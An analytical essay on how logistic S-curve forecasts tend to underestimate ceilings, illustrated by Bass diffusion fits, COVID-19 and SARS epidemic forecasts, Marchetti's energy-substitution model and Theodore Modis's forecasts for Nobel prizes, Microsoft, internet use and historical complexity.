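Market researchers ran into this problem when they fitted the Bass curve to sales of new products. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noticed that published estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of people who had bought the product by the end of the data. That is even lower than the "twice the current level" of Sandberg and colleagues.

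They refitted the curve for twelve innovations as later observations came in. On average, when the observed number of buyers rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%. If that average held throughout, doubling the number of buyers would raise the estimated ceiling by about 43%. A forecaster who checked only whether the latest sales were still below the ceiling would see nothing wrong, because the estimated ceiling kept rising too.

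Real markets can grow for reasons the model leaves out, such as a rising population or falling prices, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also ran simulations in which the Bass model was exactly right. The estimates drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing data, the fit could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate the rate at which buyers copy earlier buyers by 30%. The bias was larger when the data were noisier or ended further below the true ceiling, and smaller when there were more observations. When they made the model more flexible by adding free parameters for six of the innovations, the estimates drifted more.

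*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* later found that Bass estimates can follow opposite patterns depending on how lopsided the true adoption curve is, so a forecaster can't correct a Bass ceiling by simply adding 20%.

### Choosing the curve by its fit

Trying many S-curves and choosing one by closeness of fit alone worked poorly in simulations by Meade and Islam (1998). Their paper, *Technological Forecasting*, sorted 29 models from the forecasting literature into three classes by how early or late the inflection point comes. Even when they also considered how stable each model was, they could narrow the choice to a class of plausible models more easily than they could find the best one.

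Meade and Islam suggested combining the forecasts of several models, and the combinations tended to do better than the individual models. This is reasonable advice for forecasting the next few years of sales, where plausible curves differ only modestly, but it is less useful for estimating the ceiling. When two ceilings are as far apart as those from the logistic and Gompertz fits to the US census, there is little reason to prefer their average to either one.

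Their later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), contains a result more favourable to curve fitting: forecasts that estimate a fixed ceiling from the data are hard to beat. But a forecast can be accurate for years even if its ceiling is badly wrong, as Pearl and Reed's was.

### COVID-19 forecasts in 2020

Technology forecasters may wait decades to learn whether a ceiling was right. In 2020, epidemic forecasters often found out within weeks.

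In *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, Tátrai and Várallyay (2020) fitted S-curves to case counts up to 27 March from countries and regions around the world. They first looked for a test of reliability in Chinese regions where the outbreak seemed to be over. For each region they fitted the first ten days, then eleven, and so on, and compared each estimated total with the final one.

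The early estimates were far too high, often by a factor of 5 to 30 or more. Early ceilings from the Bass fits tended to be too low, so early estimates don't err in a consistent direction. The formula may explain part of the overestimate, since it used a power of time instead of the logistic's exponential and puts the inflection point below half the ceiling. Lockdowns probably contributed too, by ending outbreaks that had been growing fast.

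Tátrai and Várallyay used these regions to derive a rule that an estimated ceiling can be trusted if it is less than 3 times the latest count. Hong Kong's estimated total of 84,337 cases was 162 times its latest count, and they flagged it as unreliable. The fit for Brazil gave a total of 5,288 cases, with 95% of them reached by 6 April. That total was only 1.55 times the latest count, so it passed the test, but Brazil went on to record tens of millions of cases.

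The rule failed because the ratio depends on the fitted ceiling. A low fitted ceiling produces a low ratio, so the worst underestimates look the most reliable. This problem couldn't be seen in the Chinese outbreaks because they had all ended and their early fits had overestimated the ceiling.

Prasse and colleagues looked back at the first COVID-19 waves in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and South Africa and fitted a logistic curve to the first third of each, which for Belgium meant the first 36 of 108 days. The curves matched those days well but gave usable forecasts for only about four more, and their ceilings were too low. Limited testing early in the pandemic may explain some of the shortfall. Sandberg and colleagues cite a larger miss, by Peipei Wang and colleagues, who in July 2020 forecast 14.12 million infections worldwide. The actual number was soon at least ten times higher.

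New waves and policy changes account for much of this, so these failures don't measure the error of curve fitting alone. Castro, Ares and colleagues separated these effects from fitting error more carefully in *Predictability* (2020). Their model, which isn't a logistic curve, follows infections directly and lets people move in and out of lockdown. They fitted it to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March. The model matched the record well, but the range of plausible futures included both a peak and continued exponential growth. The estimated chance that the existing measures would produce a peak was 26%.

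The peak came around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the date of the peak doesn't show that the 26% was wrong. The more telling test used simulated data with no noise and no change in policy. Even then, data from the growth phase left a wide range of possible outcomes, and adding more observations did not always narrow it.

Castro and colleagues also found that a slowdown need not lead to a ceiling. In their model, a lockdown bends the curve of infections downwards even if it is too weak to stop the epidemic. In that case, growth slows but remains exponential. A logistic curve fitted to the bend would still predict a ceiling.

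### What a forecaster can report

The most useful addition to a published ceiling is the range of other ceilings that fit the data almost as well. To find this range, the forecaster fixes the ceiling, uses software to find the best-fitting growth rate and inflection point, records how far the curve misses the data, and repeats this for many ceilings. Statisticians call the result a profile.

Five exact readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 are 0.99, 1.96, 3.85, 7.41 and 13.79. The table shows the typical percentage by which the best-fitting curve misses these readings when the forecaster fixes the ceiling at different values.

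| Imposed ceiling | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2.9% |
| 50 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% |
| No ceiling | 1.7% |

If each reading had a random error of 3%, a standard 95% range for the ceiling would typically start at about 42 and have no upper limit. The data therefore support reporting "at least 42" rather than 100. Repeating the calculation with a Gompertz or Richards curve would show how much of the range depends on the formula.

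Any such range should be reported with its confidence level. Modis complains that forecasters who quote an error of 10% usually mean it at 68% confidence, so the result will fall outside the range about one time in three. His remedy for the low bias is to make several fits, each giving more weight to different data points, and keep the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Publishing all the ceilings would be more informative, because readers could see how much they depend on the weights.

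A forecaster can also show how the estimate changed as data arrived. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* did this with a Richards curve for the second wave of SARS in Toronto in 2003. Growth in cases peaked around 24 May.

| Data up to | Estimated final number of cases | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 223 | 200–247 |
| 27 May | 244 | 221–268 |
| 29 May | 271 | 241–302 |
| 31 May | 253 | 244–261 |
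| 2 June | 250 | 246–253 |
| 6 June | 249 | 247–250 |

The estimate rose from 223 to 271 in four days, fell back, and then barely moved. The range from 25 May just missed the value on which the later fits agreed, so a reader who saw only that day's result would have trusted it too much. A reader who also saw the earlier estimates would have known that the figure had not settled.

*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found the same timing in Brazil's 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks, where the estimated final size settled once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Fixing the date of the turning point in advance also helped when the assumed date was close to the real one. Epidemiologists had some basis for choosing that date because the mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce from May each year.

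## How did Marchetti's energy forecasts turn out?

Forecasters can avoid estimating a ceiling by working with market shares, which cannot exceed 100%. In the 1970s the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti did this for the world's energy supply, but his forecast was still wrong. He projected that natural gas would provide about half of that supply by 2000 and coal only a tenth, but each provided about a quarter.

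### Fisher and Pry's straight line

Marchetti started from a method for forecasting how quickly one technology replaces another. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, assumed that once a new technology has taken a few percent of a market from an old one, it will go on to take the rest along a logistic curve. This is called logistic substitution. For a share f with a ceiling of 1, the logistic formula in its logarithmic form is

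ln( f / (1 - f) ) = k(t - t0)

The ratio f / (1 - f), which is the new technology's share divided by the old one's, grows exponentially, so its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line. The forecaster fits that line to past data and extends it. Two observations are enough in principle, and any others help average out noise.

If a new product's market share rises from 5% to 10% in ten years, the ratio of its share to the rest of the market rises from 0.053 to 0.111, a factor of 2.1. If the ratio keeps growing by that factor every decade, the product's share reaches 19%, 33% and 51% over the next three decades. Fisher and Pry found that this pattern closely matched the record for changes in how industry made steel, turpentine and paint.

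### Several energy sources at once

The method needs an extra rule when more than two technologies compete. If coal, oil, gas and nuclear power each followed a straight line of their own, their shares would soon add up to more or less than 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, solved this problem at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna. They put the energy sources in the order in which they had entered the market and applied three rules:

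- A source in decline keeps falling along its straight line, whatever newer sources do.
- A new source keeps rising along its straight line.
- The oldest source that is still growing gets whatever share the others leave. Marchetti and Nakicenovic call this the saturating source.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Wood and coal are falling, gas and nuclear power are rising, and oil makes up the remainder.

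| Year | Wood | Coal | Gas | Nuclear | Oil (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 35% | 18% | 1% | 41% |
| 10 | 3% | 27% | 25% | 2% | 43% |
| 20 | 2% | 20% | 34% | 4% | 40% |
| 30 | 1% | 15% | 43% | 8% | 33% |

Oil peaks around year 10 and then declines, although its own record showed no sign of a decline. The peak comes entirely from the other four lines, so if coal stopped falling or gas stopped rising, the forecast for oil would be wrong too.

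The remaining step is to decide when oil stops taking the remainder and starts to decline along a straight line. Let y be ln(f / (1 - f)), where f is oil's share. As gas expands, y peaks and begins to fall, and for a while the fall gets closer to a straight line. The program finds the moment when y''/y', the curvature divided by the slope, is smallest, and holds the slope constant from then on. Gas, the next oldest source, then takes the remainder. Nakicenovic published the code in *Software Package for the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979). The criterion has no theory behind it. Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose it because it matched a number of past substitutions.

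### The evidence they had

Marchetti and Nakicenovic applied the method to about 300 cases, from the whole world down to American coal mining, and reported a consistently close fit. World energy shares from 1860 to 1974 lay near straight lines through two world wars and a depression. A new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market. When events pushed a share off its line, it seemed to return, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". In the United States, oil rose well above its line in the depression years and coal fell below its own, but both were back by 1940.

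Marchetti and Nakicenovic also back-tested their method by fitting the lines to world data from 1900 to 1920 only and comparing the extended lines with what followed. Fifty years later the largest error was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas. This is a good result, but the test was not fully independent, because they had designed the rules for combining the lines after seeing how the whole century went. The test also covered a period in which coal kept declining and oil and gas kept growing, so it couldn't show what would happen if one of these trends stopped.

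### What they projected

Marchetti and Nakicenovic projected from these lines that coal would be phased out fairly rapidly and that natural gas would dominate for about fifty years. They expected solar, geothermal and fusion energy to play a negligible role during that time because new sources take so long to spread.

Nuclear power was too new to give a reliable slope, so they had to assume one. Construction plans at the time implied that nuclear would supply 5–10% of world energy by 1990. They assumed a more cautious 6% for 2000 and tried 10% as an alternative. The choice changed the forecast for gas a lot, but barely changed those for oil and coal. This surprised them, though it follows from their own rule that new sources don't affect a source in decline.

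Some of the national projections were more extreme. Several of them relied on only fifteen years of data.

- In West Germany, oil would virtually disappear by 2000.
- In the Netherlands, coal would be gone by 1980 and oil by 1990.
- In Belgium, oil would be phased out around 1990 and coal around 2000.
- In the European members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) taken together, oil would be down to 10% by 2000.

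Marchetti and Nakicenovic saw the difficulty and asked what cars would run on, suggesting methanol, hydrogen or liquefied natural gas. Drivers in all these countries were still using petrol and diesel in 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic did reject at least one extrapolation. The trend in recent data implied that underground coal mining in the United States would vanish by 1980, but they called this very unlikely and expected the old trend to resume.

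The 1979 report has a section of warnings and describes its projections as exploratory. Marchetti (1984) was more confident in *On the Long-Term History of Energy Markets*. He called natural gas "the fuel of our lifetime" and gave renewable sources essentially no chance for fifty years. He ruled out a return of coal because he had never seen a declining technology revive.

### What happened

*Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compares the end-of-century shares projected by Marchetti's 1977 version of the model with the actual shares. The last column of the table is calculated from estimates for 2022 in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024), which extend data ending in 2020.

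| Source | Projected, about 2000 | Actual, about 2000 | Estimate for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | 25% |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 30% |
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 27% |

Gas's share in 2022 was 27 percentage points below Marchetti's projection. Coal was 15 points above its projection and oil 12 points above, which together equal the gas shortfall. The 2022 figures include hydropower and modern renewables, which Marchetti's world chart left out. Counting only coal, oil, gas and nuclear power would put coal at 31% and gas at 29%, and the forecast would be no more accurate.

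Nuclear power's share reached roughly the assumed 6% by 2000 but then fell below the forecast. A logistic curve through 1% in the early 1970s and 6% in 2000 gives about 20% in 2022, but Modis estimates that the actual share that year was 4%.

The forecast for renewables stayed accurate for longer. Solar and wind power were still negligible worldwide in 2000, but by Modis's figures they supplied almost 6% of the world's energy in 2022, with several years of the fifty-year period left.

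The straight lines described world energy well for about a century, but as a forecast they held for ten years at most. Devezas and colleagues report that the shares of many sources stopped changing much from the mid-1980s. Assuming in 1984 that the shares would stay constant would have given a much closer forecast for 2000 than Marchetti's paper of that year.

Modis dates the first deviations, in coal and gas, to the mid-1960s. If he is right, the break had already begun when Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted their lines to data up to 1974. Modis is less critical of the oil forecast than Devezas and colleagues are. He considers oil the one source that roughly followed the model, though with persistent deviations in the last fifteen years of data. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the charts, since he used one that Marchetti published in 1987. The scale also makes misses look small.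 On a chart of ln(f / (1 - f)) running from 1% to 99%, the 12-point gap between 25% and 37% takes up only 6% of the height. Even so, Modis, who has promoted logistic forecasting for decades, calls the original model "unquestionably no longer valid".

### Smil's objection

In *Energy at the Crossroads* (2006), his notes for a talk in Paris, the Canadian scientist and energy historian Vaclav Smil dismisses all long-range energy forecasts as worthless. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity for 2000, but the country had 81.5. In 1976 the energy analyst Amory Lovins expected small-scale renewables to cover 30% of US energy by 2000, but they delivered about a tenth of the amount he had forecast.

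By that standard, Marchetti and Nakicenovic did rather well on new sources. They doubted both the nuclear construction plans and the hopes for solar energy because energy sources had always spread slowly. Smil agrees, describing energy systems as highly inertial and expecting a new source to take decades to reach even 15–20% of its market.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic believed that political upheavals and price shocks did not alter the long-run trends in energy transitions. Smil disagreed. In an earlier paper that Devezas and colleagues quote, he argued that many forces had been reshaping the energy system since 1973, and that energy sources had stopped displacing one another and now held largely stable shares. These forces included the worldwide resurgence of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's far more efficient use of energy. The stable shares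 support his view. The energy analysts Craig, Gadgil and Koomey drew a similar lesson from past long-range forecasts, which Berkeley Lab summarises as "Do not assume fixed laws of human behavior."

Smil's figures also cast doubt on the oldest substitution in the chart, from wood to coal. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had no wood data after 1950 and assumed that the amounts were too small to matter. According to Smil, global use of wood, charcoal and crop residues roughly doubled over the twentieth century, and these fuels still provided about 10% of the world's energy in the mid-2000s. His category is broader than theirs, but wood clearly didn't leave the market the way the model requires a declining source to.

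### Attempts to rescue the model

The simplest defence, that the deviations were temporary, has weakened with time. It was reasonable at first because American oil and coal had taken about twenty years to return to their lines, so a deviation that began in the 1970s did not prove failure by 1990. Nakicenovic still described the competition between fuels as regular in the 1990s, and Modis reports that IIASA kept the model unchanged as late as 2002. Coal and gas have now been away from their lines for about half a century, and Modis finds that the gaps have widened.

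In Marchetti's defence, Devezas and colleagues suggest that he left out energy efficiency, which could count as a competing source with its own market share. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, people responded to high prices partly by using less energy, for instance by insulating buildings, instead of switching fuels.

They calculated efficiency's share from the world's economic output per unit of energy, which rose by about 45% between 1970 and 2000. If output per unit of energy has risen by a factor of 1.5 since the starting year, they count a fuel with 45% of the market as having 45/1.5 = 30% and assign the other 15% to efficiency. With this adjustment, the fossil fuels' shares decline again after the 1970s, and the curves look like another substitution.

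This may well explain why the fossil fuels as a group stopped following their earlier pattern, but it can't explain the largest error. The adjustment divides the shares of coal and gas by the same number, so it leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Marchetti's model predicted that gas would be five times coal by 2000, but the two were equal. Output per unit of energy also changes for reasons other than efficiency, such as growth in industries that need little energy. The projection to 2020 used fuel shares and efficiency gains from the US Energy Information Administration, so it wasn't an independent success for logistic curves.

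Another way to restore the straight lines is to group the fuels differently. Devezas and colleagues combine oil with gas because they often come from the same places and the same companies. Modis combines oil with coal because they are the most polluting fuels. Using data from 1965 onward, he gets nearly straight lines for most of his groups. He projects that coal and oil together, natural gas, and renewables other than hydropower will each have about 30% of the market by 2050.

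Both groupings are defensible, but they contradict each other, and each team chose its grouping after the original model had failed. Five or six energy sources can be combined in many ways, and some combinations will produce straight lines by chance. Modis's lines for nuclear power and for coal plus oil also rely only on data from 2012 to 2020. His forecast could still be right, but the straight lines are weak evidence for it.

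### Why a known limit did not help

Marchetti needed to know how far each energy source would go, but the 100% limit applies to all the sources together. The highest peaks in his world chart were 60–70%, and the height and date of each peak depended on the slopes of all the other lines. The limit ensured that the shares added up to 100%, but it couldn't show whether gas would peak at 70% or level off at 25%.

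Marchetti's forecasts relied on two assumptions that turned out to be wrong. The first was that each source's growth rate, k, stays fixed for a century. Gas had a 25% share of the market in both 2000 and 2022, so its growth rate had fallen to about zero. The second was that energy sources replace each other in sequence, each one rising, peaking and then declining for good. Coal's share had been falling for decades, but it levelled off at about a quarter of the market. The model cannot produce this pattern with any choice of slopes.

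Fisher and Pry had seen that a substitution might not run to completion. Modis points out that they warned of "locked" parts of a market, which the new technology cannot enter. World energy has several such parts. Cars and aircraft needed liquid fuel, and gas was expensive to move across oceans. Marchetti acknowledged this expense in 1984, but he treated it as a challenge for engineers and did not change his line for gas.

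## How did Modis's forecasts turn out?

Theodore Modis, the physicist who declared Marchetti's original energy model no longer valid, has published his own logistic forecasts since the 1980s. Several of his ceilings were too low. American scientists and writers soon won more Nobel Prizes than he forecast, and Microsoft kept growing long after he judged it to be about halfway through its life. He did better with a forecast about shares, and in arguments with people who expected change to accelerate without limit.

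### Logistic growth as a natural law

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis treats logistic growth as a law of nature. He writes that it applies when a "species" that can multiply competes for a limited resource and has a niche of finite size to fill. The species may be an animal, a product, a company or an artist's works. In his contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, he adds that logistic growth appears wherever there is growth in competition, and that competition can be understood very abstractly.

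By 2007 Modis had been fitting two or three logistic curves a day for 22 years, or 15,000 to 20,000 fits by his estimate. He admitted that later data had sometimes contradicted an excellent fit, and this bothered him, because "a law that becomes violated is not much of a law". He argued that the forecaster had usually made a mistake, such as choosing the wrong species, fitting the wrong quantity or underestimating the errors in the data.

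Some ecologists would accept part of this. The population ecologist Turchin argues that his field has general laws, including exponential growth, which he compares to Newton's law of inertia, and the tendency of populations to limit their own growth. But self-limited growth can follow a Gompertz curve, a Richards curve or no simple curve. To infer a ceiling from early data, Modis needs the much stronger claim that growth slows according to the logistic formula.

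Modis also accepts a good fit over a large part of the curve as evidence in itself, reasoning that a process that behaves like logistic growth must be logistic growth. But Feller's 1940 comparison of S-curves had already shown that several different curves can match the same data, so a good fit alone doesn't establish that the growth is logistic.

### American Nobel laureates

Modis fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative number of American Nobel laureates from 1901 to 1987. According to *Statistical Framework* (2024), a study of how the prizes divide among world regions, the fit was excellent. The curve implied that Americans would win fewer prizes in future and would have about 235 by the end of 2002, but they had 270. *Inaccurate forecasts of the logistic growth model for nobel prizes* (Golden and Zantek, 2004) drew attention to the error.

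Modis replied that his forecast had been 18% too low after ten years, and that he had simply been unlucky. An error of 18% was within the range he expected at 95% confidence if each data point was uncertain by 10%. (The totals in *Statistical Framework* give a smaller miss, 13% of the actual number after fifteen years.)

One weakness in his reply is that the 20% margin in his error tables applies to the ceiling, here the total number of prizes Americans will ever win. Another is that a forecast already 18% too low after ten years will probably miss the ceiling by more, because Americans keep winning prizes.

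Measuring the error against the running total also makes it look small, because most of the 235 prizes had already been awarded when Modis made the forecast. Nearly all of the 35 missing prizes belong to the fifteen years he was forecasting, so the error was more than two prizes a year.

Modis had tried to avoid too low a ceiling with his usual method, which is to make several fits and keep the highest, most often the one that gives recent data the most weight. He says he compensated carefully in this case, but the forecast was still too low.

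The deeper problem was probably that Modis fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative total of American laureates, which implies that Americans will eventually stop winning. The committees award new prizes every year, so the supply does not run out. By the end of 2025 the American total was roughly 400, depending on how one counts people with two nationalities. *Statistical Framework* found that North America's share of all the science and economics prizes awarded since 1901 was still trending upward in 2022.

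Using data up to 2009, Modis later tried a different model, in which the United States and the rest of the world compete for the prizes. It implied that each side would win about half of all future prizes. That has held so far, with Americans winning close to half of the prizes from 2010 to 2025. The forecast depended only on the balance between two established competitors staying roughly the same, not on an estimate of a final total.

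### Microsoft

Modis's forecast for Microsoft depended on whether the company would last, which the data could not settle. If Microsoft was a passing phenomenon, he wrote, a forecaster should fit its cumulative revenue since its founding, which would level off as the company faded. If it was here to stay, the forecaster should fit the revenue of each period. He called the two forecasts "dramatically different". He favoured the one based on cumulative revenue, and judged that Microsoft's niche "could well be half full at present".

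With its niche half full in 2007, Microsoft should have been close to its peak inflation-adjusted quarterly revenue, and its future revenue should have totaled about what it had already taken in.

Instead, Microsoft's revenue rose from $51 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2007 to $282 billion in fiscal 2025, more than tripling after inflation. The company had taken in roughly $360 billion in its entire history up to mid-2007, and it took in more than that in the next six years, or seven after adjusting for inflation. If there is a niche, it was at most about a fifth full when Modis thought it might be half full.

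Sandberg and colleagues found the same bias towards "halfway" in fits made before the inflection point. It is hard to say how much of the error came from the fit and how much from the decision to treat Microsoft as temporary. But by choosing to fit a logistic curve to cumulative revenue, Modis had already assumed that annual revenue would eventually decline.

### The end of the Internet boom

In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) forecast Internet use as a share of the population. The share was 68% in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world, and he saw growth slowing in all three. He concluded that the boom years were over and that significant growth outside the United States and Europe was a couple of decades away.

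Evidence from the time seemed to support him. The market research company Ipsos reported in *Internet Adoption Slowing* that the world's online population grew by only 5% in 2005, after 20% in 2004.

He was partly right about the United States, where 68% of people were already online, so the number of users could not grow by half without a larger population. His forecast for everyone else was wrong. His percentages imply that about 15% of the world was online in 2005. By about 2018 the figure was roughly half, according to United Nations data in Futures Centre's *Growth in internet access slows significantly*. Between those dates the number of users grew by about 11% a year on average. Growth eventually fell to about 5% a year, but the steep decline began in 2015, ten years after Modis declared the boom over.

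The United States and Europe have about 14% of the world's people. Even if everyone there was online by 2018, at least 42% of people elsewhere must have been online too, up from 8% in 2005. Modis expected this growth to come after a couple of decades, but it was well advanced before then. A slowdown when 68% of a population is online is decent evidence that a limit is near, but a slowdown at 8% could have many causes. A forecaster who knows that the share can reach 100% has little reason to read a slowdown that early as the end of a boom.

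### Milestones in the growth of complexity

Modis's most ambitious forecast concerns the pace of change across all of history. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 302 dates of major events from thirteen sources and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to a 1995 milestone that combines the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

He needed a number for the complexity that each milestone added. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and then assumed that all 28 were equally important. If I is that shared importance and ΔT is the gap to the next milestone, the added complexity is

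ΔC = I / ΔT

With I set to 1 and time in years, a 46-year gap gives 0.022 and a 28-year gap gives 0.036. Complexity therefore rises by definition whenever milestones come closer together.

Modis fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. One was an exponential, on which milestones get closer together until change is effectively instantaneous, an idea known as the technological singularity. The other was the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve, which peaks and then declines. He reported confidence levels of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential. Statisticians usually reject a curve only when that figure is below about 5%, so the data were compatible with both. He chose the logistic because it fitted better and on grounds of common sense. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also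 notes that the same milestones can be interpreted as the first half of a logistic curve or as the approach to a singularity.

The two curves led to very different dates. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, lists them:

| Next milestones after 1995 | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
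| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

By Modis's own count, none of the five exponential milestones had appeared, so this part of his forecast held. Extending the exponential from the same data implied several changes on the scale of the Internet within a few years of each other, and Modis was right to doubt that. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he also suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements including AI.

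In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, comparable in importance to the Internet. It came ten years before the logistic date and fourteen years after the exponential one, so the logistic forecast was closer. But Modis had also forecast that change had reached its maximum rate, and AI's early arrival is evidence against that.

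The highest point of the 2002 curve corresponds to a gap of about 38 years. If the curve was right, milestones of equal importance would never again come closer together than that, and AI came after 28. The complexity added by the previous milestone, the Internet, was therefore about a third higher than the supposed maximum. Modis refitted the curve with AI included, this time using only the 14 milestones since the domestication of fire:

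| | 2002 fit | 2025 fit |
|---|---|---|
| Latest milestone | 1995 | 2023 |
| Date of the peak | About 1990 | About 2016 |
| Ceiling of accumulated complexity | 0.138 | 0.195 |
| Next milestone expected | 2033 | 2052 |

(The 2016 date comes from placing the new midpoint between the Internet and AI, which is the calculation that gives 1990 for the old one.)

Over 23 years, the estimated peak moved about 26 years later and the ceiling rose by about 40%. Changes to the list of milestones may explain some of this. A second version of the fit, using only the major events, raises the ceiling by a third. Both results are what one would expect from a fit that always places the inflection point near the present. The 2002 curve was 50.1% complete at its estimated peak in 1990. The two candidate curves differed noticeably only at the most recent data point, so the case for a peak rested on a single gap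 between milestones.

Modis draws the opposite conclusion, writing that AI's arrival seems to reinforce his 2002 claim that "we are sitting on top of the world", because the new bell curve has the same width as the old one and again peaks around now. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, is more cautious. He calls the milestones a heuristic indicator and says that complexity *may* be at a historical peak, but he still describes the curve's later descent as inevitable.

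Modis's dates give some support to the weaker claim that change is no longer accelerating as quickly. The last five gaps between milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. They are not shrinking as fast as they did between the Renaissance and the early twentieth century, but they are still shrinking, and a peak would require them to start growing.

The choice of milestones adds further uncertainty. Modis asked more than 100 Nobel laureates for suggestions, took 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them, and counted an event as major if it appeared at least twice in his data. This was a sensible attempt to reduce his own influence, but he points out that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which alone could make milestones seem to crowd together. He thinks this problem is small for the most important events. That may be true of the printing press, but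 nobody can yet know how important AI or the Internet will seem beside it in a thousand years.

### Can such a forecast be shown wrong?

In his 1992 book *Predictions*, Modis explains how he treats failed forecasts. He writes, in a passage reproduced in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), that economists and meteorologists change their models when the evidence contradicts them. For natural growth in competition, however, he says "the theory is fundamental", and forecasters must attribute any deviation to how they used the model.

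He allows two main exceptions, when the growing thing turns into a different species and when circumstances stop being natural. The second covers only events of a kind never seen in the period covered by the data, such as a nuclear war. When marketers asked Modis what would happen to a forecast if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened during that period. They said it had happened many times, and he replied that such launches were therefore natural circumstances and the curve already allowed for them.

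This rule is useful because a forecaster can apply it before knowing the outcome. It also rules out the most obvious excuse for the Microsoft forecast, that the company moved into cloud computing. Before 2007 Microsoft had already expanded from programming languages to operating systems, office software and game consoles, so entering new markets was a natural circumstance for it.

Modis gives no such rule for deciding when something has become a different species. He says only that this exception would require "a major change", so a defender could still argue that a company selling cloud computing is not the one he was forecasting. He uses the term flexibly himself, treating the Soviet Union as a better-defined species than the United States because the American population took 150 years to form and people from other cultures keep arriving. By that standard, American Nobel laureates were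 always a doubtful subject for a logistic curve, but he answered his critics by citing the error margin and did not withdraw the forecast.

In his contribution to *Forecasting*, Modis also allows a value above the curve to count as a "natural" deviation if the curve will reach the same level later. Since a logistic curve eventually reaches every level below its ceiling, this could excuse almost any early overshoot. It can't excuse growth past the ceiling, so the ceiling is still the easiest part of the forecast to test.

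With these exceptions, the law becomes a conditional claim that growth will follow the curve as long as the species and its circumstances stay the same. That may well be true in many cases. But no result can count against the law if people decide whether the condition held only after seeing the result, as with the similar condition that Pearl and Reed attached to their population forecast.

Bad luck is harder to rule out, because even a perfect method with a 90% margin fails one time in ten. If all of Modis's 15,000 to 20,000 fits had met the conditions of his rule, and every process had been truly logistic, between 1,500 and 2,000 of the ceilings would still have missed by more than 20%. A few failures or successes therefore can't show whether he is right. The useful figure would be the success rate over a complete list of forecasts made in advance, ideally scored by an independent person.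 Modis has gone further towards this than most forecasters. The Innovation Show's *an s shaped adventure 1 with theodore modis* describes his book *Predictions: Twenty Years Later*, in which he compares his old forecasts with what happened.

A single forecast can also be made testable. The forecaster would name the quantity and the data source, give a range for the ceiling with its confidence level, and list the events that would cancel the forecast. For Microsoft, a niche half full in 2007 and a 20% margin on the ceiling would have meant that cumulative revenue, adjusted for inflation, should never exceed 2.4 times its 2007 level. Microsoft passed that limit around 2016.

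The complexity forecast could be tested in the same way. The gap between the Internet and AI was 28 years, so a milestone of equal importance before 2051 would mean that complexity, as Modis defines it, was still rising after his latest peak. His forecast of 2050 to 2052 straddles that date, so a milestone a decade earlier or later would be much more informative than one within that range. For the test to be fair, someone would have to decide now what will count as a milestone.

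## Why do ceilings move after they have been estimated?

Microsoft outgrew the ceiling implied by Modis's forecast partly by selling cloud computing, a business it entered after 2007. A ceiling estimated from past data applies only to the process that produced those data. If a new method, resource or price starts another round of growth, the total can far exceed a ceiling that was correct for the first round.

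### A sum of two logistic curves

The simplest model of this adds a second logistic curve to the first:

y(t) = L1 / (1 + exp(-k1(t - t1))) + L2 / (1 + exp(-k2(t - t2)))

Suppose the first wave has a ceiling of 100 and an inflection point in year 20, and the second has a ceiling of 400 and an inflection point in year 50. Both have a growth rate of 0.4.

| Year | First wave | Second wave | Total |
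|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.00005 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 50.0 | 0.0025 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 98.2 | 0.13 | 98.3 |
| 40 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 107.2 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 200.0 | 300.0 |
| 60 | 100.0 | 392.8 | 492.8 |

A forecaster who applies the three-point method to the totals for years 10, 20 and 30 gets a ceiling of 100.1, but the total later approaches 500. The data have almost no noise and cover nearly the whole first wave, so the forecast easily meets Debecker and Modis's rule of half the curve.

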